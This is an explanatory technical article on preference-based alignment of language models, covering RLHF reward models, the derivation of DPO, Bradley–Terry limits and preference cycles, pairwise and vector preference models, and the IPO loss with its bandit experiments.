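# Preference-based alignment beyond pointwise reward models: IPO, KTO, Nash-MD and DNO

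## How language models are trained on comparisons, and what DPO assumes

In preference-based alignment, people, or models standing in for them, judge a language model's responses, and an algorithm shifts the model towards the responses they preferred. This stage follows pretraining, in which the model learns only to predict the next piece of text. Most of the judgements are comparisons, because an annotator can usually pick the better of two answers more easily than write a good one.

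The standard method converts the comparisons into a pointwise reward, a score given to each response on its own, and trains the model to produce responses that score well. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), published in 2023, removes the separate scoring model but still assumes that each response has such a score. Several later methods drop or change that assumption. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) limits how much a comparison can change the model, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) learns from single responses marked good or bad, and Nash mirror descent (Nash-MD) and Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) look for a model that no other model beats.

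### From demonstrations to a reward model

The familiar form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes from OpenAI, where Ouyang, Wu and colleagues turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

The process starts with supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote the answers they wanted the model to give to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to predict those answers word by word. Fine-tuning datasets have since grown much larger. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an open recipe from Amazon, uses 9.01 million examples from public datasets, some of them written by other models.

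A language model can be treated as a policy π, a probability distribution over responses, where π(y | x) is the probability that the model answers prompt x with response y. The reference policy, π_ref, is usually a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model, and later training keeps π close to it.

Next, to collect comparisons, labelers at OpenAI ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l. Two labelers agreed about 73% of the time, so the data contain a good deal of real disagreement as well as noise.

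Ouyang and colleagues then trained a reward model on the pairs. They took a fine-tuned language model, removed its final layer, and had it output a single number r(x, y) instead of text. To learn such numbers from comparisons one needs a rule that links scores to choices, and the usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952:

P(y ≻ y' | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

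Here P(y ≻ y' | x) is the preference function, the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers y to y'. Suppose response A has reward 2, B has 1 and C has 0. Annotators should then prefer A to B with probability σ(1) = 0.73, B to C with the same probability, and A to C with probability σ(2) = 0.88. Adding 10 to all three rewards leaves these probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between rewards. Under this rule, the probabilities for A against B and B against C determine the probability for A against C, so the rule cannot represent a population that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

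Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the pairs, which is ordinary maximum likelihood. The resulting reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers whose comparisons were in the training data, and 69.6% of those made by held-out labelers.

### The objective and its optimum

In the last step the policy itself changes. It should earn a high reward without straying far from the reference policy, and the standard objective expresses both aims:

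J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

with y sampled from π. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). It is zero when the two policies coincide and grows as they part. The number τ sets the price of moving away (the OpenAI paper and the DPO paper both write β). Without the penalty a policy can drift towards odd responses that the reward model happens to overrate, because the reward model has learned only from responses of a certain kind.

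OpenAI maximised this objective with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples responses, scores them and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. This worked well enough that labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But PPO takes a lot of compute, is often unstable, and requires sampling from the model throughout training.

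The objective also has an exact solution on paper. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the proof in a few lines. Fix one prompt and drop x from the notation. Divide J by τ, write r(y)/τ as log exp(r(y)/τ), and merge the logarithms:

J(π)/τ = Σ π(y) · log[ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ) / π(y) ].

The numerator inside the logarithm is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Let Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ) be its sum over all responses, and define

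π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ) / Z.

Substituting gives J(π)/τ = −KL(π ‖ π*) + log Z. The term log Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so J reaches its maximum exactly when π = π*. The best policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

In the example above, A and B have rewards 2 and 1. If the reference policy chooses between them evenly, the optimal policy picks A with probability 0.73 at τ = 1, while at τ = 0.1 the odds in favour of A are about 22,000 to one. If the reference policy picks A only one time in ten, the optimal policy at τ = 1 raises that probability to 0.23. B remains more likely despite its lower reward because the penalty keeps the optimal policy close to the reference policy.

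### From the optimum to the DPO loss

The closed form is hard to use directly, because Z is a sum over every possible response to a prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way round this by reading the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = τ · log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + τ · log Z(x).

So the reward of a response equals a log-ratio of two probabilities, scaled by τ, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley–Terry formula contains only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. In that difference the term τ · log Z(x) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels:

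P(y ≻ y' | x) = σ( τ · log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) − τ · log(π*(y' | x) / π_ref(y' | x)) ).

Every quantity on the right is now a probability that a language model can compute for a given response. The last step is to replace the unknown π* with the policy π in training and to fit it by maximum likelihood, just as one would fit a reward model. That is the DPO loss, averaged over the pairs:

−log σ( τ · log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − τ · log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) ).

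Minimising the DPO loss requires no reward model, no PPO and no sampling during training. Each step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, weighting each pair by how wrong the model's current ordering is. At the start, when π equals π_ref, both log-ratios are zero and every pair has weight σ(0) = 0.5. The weight falls to 0.12 when the preferred response's scaled log-ratio is 2 higher than the rejected one's, and rises to 0.88 when it is 2 lower. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

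In DPO, the policy also serves as the reward model. The implied reward is the log-ratio log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), which is still pointwise because it can be computed for a single response without comparing it to another. The loss assumes that differences between these rewards explain the annotators' choices. Writing the reward in this form does not narrow the range of rewards available. Two reward functions that differ only by a term depending on the prompt yield the same Bradley–Terry probabilities and the same optimal policy, and Rafailov and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, that every family of such equivalent rewards contains a member of the form τ · log(π / π_ref).

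### How far the two methods agree

Giving each response a single score can distort preferences when the Bradley–Terry assumption is false. Azar and colleagues show that DPO has the same distortions as reward-model RLHF, even though it has no explicit reward model. For any preference function, if a finite best fit of Bradley–Terry rewards exists, the RLHF optimum for those rewards and the DPO optimum are the same policy. This is because the DPO loss of a policy equals the Bradley–Terry loss of the reward that the policy implies. A policy with a lower DPO loss than the RLHF optimum would therefore imply a reward that fits better than the best fit, which is a contradiction.

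A finite best fit does not always exist. If one response is preferred to another in every recorded comparison between them, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their rewards grows, so no finite reward minimises it. This case motivated IPO.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the two methods pursue different objectives when, as in the situation computed above, the reference policy favours the worse response so strongly that the optimal policy favours it too. This situation can arise, but the conclusion seems too strong. The substitution that produces the DPO loss holds whichever response the reference policy favours, and the proof by Azar and colleagues makes no exception for such cases. The better reading is that the two methods share an optimum, which can be one nobody wanted. Yang and colleagues are still right that the DPO gradient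 weakens as the preferred response's probability rises relative to its reference probability, so training may stall while the model still favours the rejected response.

A more serious limit is that the closed form assumes a policy that can represent any distribution over responses, which no real network can do. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that DPO then selects the implied reward closest to the true one among those the network can express, where the measure of closeness depends on how often each pair was compared. In the paper's example, three responses have true rewards 1, 2 and 0, and the policy has one adjustable parameter, which can raise the first response's probability only by lowering the second's. If most of the data compare the first response with the third, DPO makes the first more likely and the second,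 which is the best, less likely, and the average reward drops below its starting value. This happens even with unlimited data that fit Bradley–Terry perfectly. Two-stage RLHF avoids the problem here because it learns the rewards separately and then looks for the best policy the network can represent.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with unlimited data, RLHF does at least as well as DPO when the policy is the weak part, and DPO does at least as well as RLHF when the reward model is the weak part. For limited data, the paper constructs a task whose reward depends on only a few of many features, where training a separate reward model takes far fewer samples than DPO.

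In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained explicit and implied rewards on the same data, with the same loss, from the same six language models of one to eight billion parameters. The implied rewards ranked paraphrased or translated responses less accurately than the explicit ones, apparently because they rely on particular words. They did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. The experiments tested ranking, not the text the models write, but they confirm that the choice between explicit and implied rewards matters in practice even when the theory treats the two as equivalent.

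### Where the comparisons come from, and who judges

DPO was originally an offline method, because the pairs exist before training starts and the comparison policy μ, which wrote the responses shown to annotators, stays fixed. PPO uses on-policy data, sampled from the model as it trains. The DPO loss works with either kind of data, but the choice strongly affects the results. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on pairs labelled by a reward model, and varied only how often they refreshed the model that generated the responses. On a common benchmark, the starting model scored 27.3%, offline DPO 53.2%, DPO with responses refreshed every ten steps 81.6%, and DPO with fresh responses at every step 83.1%. All these runs used a pointwise reward, so when a later method trains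 on fresh responses and beats offline DPO, the fresh responses may account for much of the gain.

In many of these experiments, AI models do the judging instead of humans. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare summaries and checked its judgments against people's. On DPO's summaries, humans agreed with GPT-4 on 67% to 70% of pairs, depending on the instructions it received, and with each other on 65%. AI judges now also supply training data. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model of that name, describes a DPO stage built on pairs with a clear gap in quality, which its developers created by pairing a response with a deliberately worse one. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), Olmo 3's preference data include 125,000 such pairs and another 125,000 judged by GPT-4.1. Reward-model RLHF also remains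 in use. It is the last of the eight stages in the Amazon recipe, where Chang and colleagues placed it late because a preference reward is the easiest kind to game.

AI judges are biased, especially toward longer answers. AlpacaEval 2.0, the benchmark in the Llama experiment, has a version of GPT-4 compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) found that the baseline model's own win rate was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked to be detailed. To calculate a length-controlled win rate, the paper fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model, the instruction and the difference in length, then sets the length term to zero. This narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%, and raised the benchmark's correlation with Chatbot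 Arena, which ranks models by human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98.

Length control only partly corrects for length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's length-controlled score still ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the length requested. The choice of judge matters more. Lanchantin and colleagues got 38.3% for offline DPO and 60.1% for the online version when they used GPT-4o as the judge instead of the older GPT-4. The gap between the two methods remained, but the scores changed. Length-controlled win rates from different papers are comparable only if the judge and the baseline are the same.

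The methods that came after DPO differ in their training signal, which can be a choice between two responses, a verdict on a single response, or an estimate of how often one response would beat another. They also differ in what they compare the policy with during training. Some use responses collected once from a fixed policy, while others use responses from an opponent that changes during training and may be the policy itself.

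## What a single score per response leaves out

The preference function P(y ≻ y' | x) can take any value for each pair of responses, as long as the values for a pair and its reverse sum to one. Giving each response a single score makes the values for different pairs depend on each other.

### A cycle made by consistent people

Suppose three annotators rank responses A, B and C, and none of them contradicts themselves:

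- Annotator 1 prefers A to B and B to C.
- Annotator 2 prefers B to C and C to A.
- Annotator 3 prefers C to A and A to B.

Suppose three annotators compare responses A, B and C. Annotators 1 and 3 prefer A to B, annotators 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and annotators 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so each preference has a two-thirds majority. A single score per response cannot reproduce all three majorities, because it would need r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(C) and r(C) > r(A). Social choice theorists call this pattern a Condorcet cycle.

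Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if no pair of responses is tied, scores can order every pair as the majority does exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle. Without a cycle, these preferences put the responses in a single order, and any numbers that decrease from the most to the least preferred response work as scores.

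The Bradley–Terry model is more restrictive, because it also constrains how strong the preferences can be. If 90% of annotators prefer A to B and 90% prefer B to C, the odds of 9 to 1 multiply to 81 to 1, so 98.8% must prefer A to C. If only 60% do, the preferences still contain no cycle, but no set of Bradley–Terry rewards fits all three percentages.

### What the fit does instead

Training returns scores even for preferences that no scores can represent. To see which ones, take n responses to one prompt. Let p_ij be the probability that an annotator prefers response i to response j, r_i the reward of response i, and w_ij the share of all comparisons that set i against j. With unlimited data the Bradley–Terry loss is

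L = −Σ w_ij · [ p_ij · log σ(r_i − r_j) + p_ji · log σ(r_j − r_i) ],

summed over pairs. The derivative of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), and p_ji = 1 − p_ij, so the derivative of the loss with respect to r_i simplifies to

∂L/∂r_i = −Σ_j w_ij · [ p_ij − σ(r_i − r_j) ].

At the minimum this is zero for every response, which gives

Σ_j w_ij · p_ij = Σ_j w_ij · σ(r_i − r_j).

The left side is the number of comparisons that response i wins, and the right side is the number that the fitted rewards predict it will win. Training therefore matches each response's total wins, but not necessarily its results against specific other responses.

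If annotators compare all pairs equally often, the weights cancel. Adding one half to both sides, for an imaginary comparison of response i with itself, turns the right side into F(r_i), where F(t) = Σ_j σ(t − r_j), summed over all n responses. F is the same increasing function for every response, so one response gets a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher average win rate, meaning the chance of beating a response drawn uniformly from the set. The Borda count, a voting rule, produces the same ranking. The result also holds for DPO's implied rewards if the policy can represent any distribution, because DPO then minimises the same loss.

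*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) also describes reward-model methods as choosing the option with the largest row sum in the table of preferences. The paper calls this option the Copeland winner, but when the table's entries are probabilities, it is the response with the highest average win rate.

In the three-annotator cycle, every response has an average win rate of one half, so the reward model gives all three the same reward. It predicts 50% for each pair, but the true figure is 67%. With finite data the rewards will differ slightly by chance, and a policy trained with a weak KL penalty will turn that small difference into a strong preference for one response. Swamy and colleagues object that the choice among the tied responses is then arbitrary.

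The fit can also mislead when there is no cycle. Suppose 55% of annotators prefer A to B, 55% prefer A to C, and 95% prefer B to C. A majority prefers A to each of its rivals, but B has the higher average win rate because it beats C so heavily. Solving the condition above for these numbers gives the following predictions:

| Preference | Annotators | Fit with all pairs equally common | Fit with B–C a tenth as common as the others |
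|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 39% | 51% |
| A over C | 55% | 71% | 59% |
| B over C | 95% | 79% | 58% |

When all pairs are sampled equally, the fit ranks B first, even though most annotators prefer A to B. If the B–C pair appears less than one seventh as often as each of the other pairs, the fit ranks A first, although the annotators' opinions have not changed.

In practice, the pairs usually come from a language model. If a comparison policy μ writes both responses independently, w_ij is proportional to μ(y_i) · μ(y_j), and the same argument shows that the fit ranks responses by their average win rate against μ. In the three-annotator cycle, A gets the highest score if the policy mostly writes B, and C gets the highest score if it mostly writes A. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that a reward model implicitly scores a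 response relative to the responses in its training data. It concludes that developers who alternate between training the policy and collecting new comparisons have to retrain the reward model each time.

This dependence disappears if the Bradley–Terry model holds and the scores are unrestricted, because the true rewards then satisfy the condition for each pair separately, whatever the weights. In the example from Gopalan and colleagues, the reversal instead occurred because the policy was too limited to express the rewards.

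### Models that read two responses at once

A pairwise preference model avoids these distortions by taking the prompt and both responses as input and returning the probability that the first response is better. Munos and colleagues suggest starting with a language model that can already answer "which is better, 1 or 2?" and training it on human choices. The loss is the cross-entropy, which is −log of the probability the model assigned to the annotator's choice.

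For a single pair, the expected loss is −p · log q − (1 − p) · log(1 − q), where p is the true preference and q is the model's output. This loss is lowest when q = p. A sufficiently flexible model can reach this minimum for every pair, so its ideal output does not depend on how often each pair appears or who wrote the responses. But a real model learns from limited data, and Munos and colleagues acknowledge that its accuracy still depends on how much of each kind of response is in that data.

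This flexibility requires more computation. Scoring K responses takes K passes through a reward model, but comparing every pair takes K(K − 1)/2 passes through a pairwise model. For sixteen responses, that is 16 passes versus 120. The order of the two responses in a pair also matters. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that language models treat earlier and later text differently, so swapping the responses can change the prediction even after training on shuffled pairs. Averaging over both orders removes this effect but doubles the number of passes.

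Pairwise models may also need more annotations. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) analyzes a toy case with K responses in which scores do explain the preferences and annotators label every pair the same number of times. A reward model can pool the K − 1 comparisons that involve a response, while an unrestricted pairwise estimate uses only the labels for that pair. The upper bound on the pairwise estimate's largest error is greater by a factor of order √K. This does not prove that the error itself is larger, but it suggests that, when scores are adequate, a policy trained against a pairwise model would have more mistakes to exploit.

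When preferences form a cycle, even a perfect pairwise model doesn't determine which response to train towards, so some later methods look for a policy that no other policy beats.

### A vector instead of a score

Zhang and colleagues propose a compromise, the general preference model. It reads each response once, like a reward model, but gives it a vector v of 2k numbers instead of a single score. The preference between two responses is

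P(y ≻ y' | x) = σ(⟨R v_y, v_y'⟩),

where the angle brackets denote the inner product and R is a fixed matrix that rotates each successive pair of coordinates by 90 degrees.

With two coordinates, v_y = (a, b) and v_y' = (a', b'), the inner product is a·b' − b·a'. Swapping the responses changes its sign, so the two probabilities always sum to one and order effects cannot arise. If the second coordinate is always 1, the inner product reduces to a − a', which gives the Bradley–Terry model. Three unit vectors spaced equally around a circle produce a cycle. The inner product from each vector to the next is sin 120° ≈ 0.87, so each response beats the next with probability σ(0.87) ≈ 0.70.

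With enough coordinates, the model can represent any table of preferences, but two coordinates are too few for some. Two coordinates place each response as a vector in a plane, where it beats only the vectors on one side of it. The three responses in a cycle are spread all around the circle, so no fourth response can beat all of them. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) reports that a two-coordinate version failed to learn cycles in synthetic data, which included sets where a fourth response beat all three. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which builds a training method on the model, traces the formula to an older branch of utility theory that allowed for intransitive preferences.

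Zhang and colleagues trained vector and score models on the same set of about 80,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a model picks the better of two responses. With a two-billion-parameter base model, the vector version averaged 82.3% and the score version 74.9%. With an eight-billion-parameter base model, the averages were closer, at 91.9% and 90.6%. Every vector design they tried beat the score model at the smaller size. At the larger size, the vector designs ranged from 90.2% to 91.9%, and three of the sixteen did worse than the score model. RewardBench does not test for cycles, so the gain at the smaller size probably has some other source.

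Zhang and colleagues tested the vector model and the score models on four datasets made of cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. They built the cycles from ratings on several criteria, switching criterion from one comparison to the next, so that A might beat B on honesty while B beats C on helpfulness. The vector model reached 100% accuracy and the score models between 50% and 62.9%. Score models rank the responses, and no ranking can get more than two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so they could not have exceeded 67%. The experiment shows that the vector model can learn a cycle, but provides no evidence that annotators produce them.

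The benefit for the trained policy is also doubtful. After three rounds of training with the smaller preference models, the policy trained on vectors had a raw AlpacaEval win rate of 48.3%, against 44.2% for the one trained on scores. But its answers were about 20% longer, and its length-controlled win rate was lower, at 37.7% against 42.2%. The policy trained on vectors also had a lower length-controlled win rate in the paper's other three comparisons of this kind.

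### How common cycles are

A count of cycles means little without a baseline, because noise produces cycles too. Suppose three responses have rewards 2, 1 and 0, and preferences between them follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. If a different annotator labels each pair once, the three labels still form a cycle 13% of the time. With equal rewards, this rises to 25%. Distinguishing a real cycle from noise requires repeating the same comparisons many times.

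Psychologists have long disagreed about whether individual people have cyclic preferences. Amos Tversky reported in 1969 that some people choose in cycles when the options differ in more than one respect, such as the odds and the prize of a gamble. In 2011 Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober re-examined Tversky's data along with more than 20 other studies and found that much of the evidence is consistent with people having a coherent ranking at any given moment, but one that can change over time. The dispute matters less for alignment because the three-annotator example only requires people to disagree with each other.

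How often disagreement leads to a majority cycle depends on how the disagreement is structured. Liu and colleagues simulated random mixtures of the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6% of the mixtures produced a majority cycle. They also study a Luce model, in which each response has a positive weight and an annotator builds a ranking by repeatedly picking from the remaining responses with probability proportional to weight. They prove that, with at least three annotators and bounded weights, the probability of at least one majority cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. They conclude that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences.

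That conclusion does not follow for a large population. In the Luce model, the probability that an annotator ranks response i above response j is λ_i / (λ_i + λ_j), where λ_i is the weight of response i. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with reward log λ, so the preference function of the whole population contains no cycle. The cycles come from majority votes in small panels, where chance often decides between responses of similar quality. For any fixed set of responses with different weights, cycles become rarer as the panel grows. The theorem is therefore a reason not to treat the majority of a few annotators as the view of the public.

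A cycle may also be harmless. In another example from Liu and colleagues, three responses form a cycle, but majorities of 51% to 53% prefer a fourth response to each of them, so the fourth is still an obvious candidate for the best.

Real populations disagree in structured ways that can produce cycles. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, fitted a mixture of consistent rankings to human votes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a runaway car should sacrifice. The largest component, with 59% of the weight, favoured sparing children and pregnant women, while another, with 26%, favoured sparing people of high status, such as doctors and executives. The remaining 15% followed neither pattern. These figures do not show whether the disagreement produces a majority cycle.

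*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured how often AI judges' preferences are intransitive. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compared answers to the AlpacaEval instructions from models in groups of three. Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders, and the results were averaged. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive on 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, depending on the group, and most often when the three models were of similar quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were intransitive on 20.9% to 22.9%, not far below the 25% that coin tosses would give.

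Much of this intransitivity comes from position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. Position bias affected more than 96% of the instructions that GPT-3.5-Turbo judged. It doesn't explain every cycle, though, because GPT-4-Turbo also produced some on instructions where swapping the answers changed none of its choices. Asking the judge to reason before answering reduced position bias but increased the number of intransitive cases.

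When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4 Turbo's preferences over all instructions, they found no cycles among the 20 models they compared, but the strengths of preference still departed slightly from the Bradley–Terry model. GPT-4 Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. Under that model, GPT-4 Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72% of their comparisons.

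Other studies have found similar rates. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5 when they judge long answers to questions. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found that cycles became rarer as capability rose across 20 models, with a correlation of −0.67 on items from Quora. On a second set of tasks, the evidence for this trend largely disappeared without the models that had strong position bias. If stronger judges do produce fewer cycles, this argument for abandoning scores will weaken as judges improve.

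The best test of the noise explanation comes from Chawla and colleagues, who asked seven open-weight models to make the same choices repeatedly. The models compared jokes, Moral Machine characters, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes, with 50 items in each set, four wordings of the question and both orders of presentation. If choices come from a single ranking plus independent noise, they must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which means that a model that chooses A over B and B over C at least half the time must choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The violations were significantly greater than noise would produce for nearly every combination of model and task, and they persisted when the analysis held the wording and order fixed.

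Strong stochastic transitivity can fail without a cycle. The preferences in the table above violate it because only 55% of annotators prefer A to C, but the condition requires at least 95%. So a violation is strong evidence against the Bradley–Terry model but weaker evidence of cycles. But Chawla and colleagues did find some clear cycles. When asked whom to sacrifice, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

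A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the models' unseen choices better than one ranking did. The rankings may reflect different values on moral questions, but on factual ones they reflect patchy knowledge. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for example, placed Denver third by population among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in the dominant one. A more flexible preference model trained on such a judge's choices would reproduce these errors more closely.

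## IPO: limiting how far a comparison can push the model

Suppose an annotator compares two responses once and prefers the first. The DPO loss for that pair keeps falling as the model makes the first response more likely relative to the second, however large that ratio already is. Many preference datasets consist of such single comparisons. Azar and colleagues attribute this problem to how RLHF and DPO turn preferences into rewards. Their alternative, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), gives each comparison a finite target.

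### One objective for RLHF, DPO and IPO

The paper starts from a family of objectives called ΨPO, after the Greek letter psi. For a single prompt, the policy should maximise

E[Ψ(P(y ≻ y'))] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y comes from the policy in training and y' from the comparison policy μ. Ψ can be any function that never decreases. The objective uses the preference function directly, so it needs no Bradley–Terry assumption.

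Averaging Ψ(P(y ≻ y')) over y' gives each response y a single number, g(y), which serves as its reward. The optimal policy therefore has the usual form, π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(g(y)/τ).

RLHF and DPO correspond to setting Ψ to the log-odds, Ψ(q) = log(q / (1 − q)), the inverse of the logistic function σ. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, P(y ≻ y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), so applying Ψ recovers the reward difference r(y) − r(y'). Averaging over y' gives r(y) minus a constant, which does not affect the optimum, so the objective has the same solution as RLHF and DPO. If Bradley–Terry does not hold, this equivalence fails, because the objective averages log-odds while a Bradley–Terry fit matches each response's total wins.

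Log-odds have no upper limit and are infinite at a preference of 100%. Raising a preference from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the log-odds, as much as raising it from 50% to 91%.

IPO uses the identity function, Ψ(q) = q. The reward g(y) is then P(y ≻ μ), the average win rate of y against μ, which always lies between 0 and 1. This bound also limits how far the optimal policy can move from the reference policy. If the reference policy also serves as μ, its win rate is 1/2 and its KL penalty is zero, so its objective value is 1/2. The optimal policy must do at least as well with a win rate of at most 1, so its KL penalty is at most 1/2 and its KL divergence is at most 1/(2τ).

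### From the objective to the loss

Maximising this objective directly would require reinforcement learning and an estimate of every response's win rate. Azar and colleagues avoid both. They define the log-ratio gap

h_π(y, y') = log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) − log(π(y') / π_ref(y')),

which, multiplied by τ, is the difference between the rewards that DPO would assign to the two responses. For the optimal policy, the normalising constant cancels and

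h(y, y') = [P(y ≻ μ) − P(y' ≻ μ)] / τ.

One could fit a policy by minimising the average squared difference between the two sides of this equation, over pairs from μ. But estimating the win rates on the right takes many comparisons per response, and a typical dataset has one label per pair. Let I(y, y') be 1 if the annotator preferred y and 0 otherwise. The paper proves that this label can replace the difference in win rates, which gives the loss

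E[(h_π(y, y') − I(y, y')/τ)²].

Replacing the win-rate difference with the label changes the loss only by a constant that does not depend on π. For a single pair the two can differ, since two equally good responses have a win-rate difference of 0 but a label that averages one half. These errors cancel over all pairs. Both squares contain the same h² term, and terms without π do not affect the minimum, so it is enough to show that the product of h with the label has the same average as the product of h with the win-rate difference. Write f(y) for log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), so that h = f(y) − f(y'). If y and y' are drawn independently from μ, both products average to E[f(y) · (2P(y ≻ μ) − 1)], because the average win rate of μ against itself is one half.

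This step is why IPO uses the identity function rather than another bounded function. The average of the label is P, but the average of Ψ applied to the label is generally not Ψ(P).

The last step uses each comparison in both orders, once as (y_w, y_l) with label 1 and once as (y_l, y_w) with label 0. The average of (h − 1/τ)² and h² equals, up to a constant,

(h_π(y_w, y_l) − 1/(2τ))².

The IPO loss is an ordinary regression that fits the log-ratio gap between the preferred and rejected responses to a target of 1/(2τ). At τ = 0.1 the target is 5, so the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one should rise by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. If the gap grows past the target, the gradient pushes it back. DPO's gradient weakens as the gap grows but never changes direction.

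### When one response always wins

In an example with two responses, y1 and y2, the reference policy and μ are both uniform and every annotator prefers y1. DPO's optimal policy then gives y1 probability 1, whatever the strength τ of the KL penalty. Under IPO, y1 has a win rate of 3/4 against μ, since half of its opponents are copies of itself, and y2 has a win rate of 1/4. The optimal probability of y1 is therefore σ(1/(2τ)), which is 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.99 at τ = 0.1. It approaches one half as τ grows, so τ again controls the distance from the reference policy.

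Comparing IPO and DPO at the same τ exaggerates how conservative IPO is. When annotators are split almost evenly, log-odds change four times as fast as probabilities, so IPO at τ = 0.25 corresponds roughly to DPO at τ = 1. The table shows how the optimal probability of y1 depends on the share of annotators who prefer it.

| Annotators preferring y1 | DPO, τ = 1 | IPO, τ = 1 | IPO, τ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
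| 60% | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.88 |

With τ adjusted, the methods nearly agree on moderate preferences and part ways close to unanimity.

Small samples of annotators often look unanimous, even if true unanimity is rare. If 80% of annotators prefer y1, three of them will all choose it 51% of the time. With one label per pair, every recorded preference is unanimous. In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) show that if each prompt has only two responses and one label, the policy that minimises the DPO loss does not depend on the reference policy. IPO's solution still depends on it. They add that DPO models in practice retain some of the reference policy, which they attribute to implicit constraints in training.

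An explicit reward model often avoids the problem because it underfits. On one-sided data the best-fitting rewards are infinite, but a reward model trained with regularisation gives finite ones. The KL penalty can then limit how far the policy moves. For example, if the reward model gives the preferred response a lead of 3, it predicts a preference of 95%. If the two responses start out equally likely, training the policy on these rewards gives the preferred response a probability of 0.95 at τ = 1 and 0.73 at τ = 3. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model to underfit.

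Azar and colleagues offer this explanation as an observation from practice and do not test it. They also acknowledge that early stopping can limit how far DPO moves from the reference policy, but that distance then depends on when training stops as well as on τ.

### The bandit experiments

Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on bandit problems, in which a policy chooses among a few responses without a prompt. In their main experiment, the data contained one comparison for each pair of three responses: A beat B, B beat C, and A beat C. The policy had one parameter per response, and they trained it for 18,000 steps with each of ten random seeds. DPO moved all the probability to A at every τ they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when τ was large.

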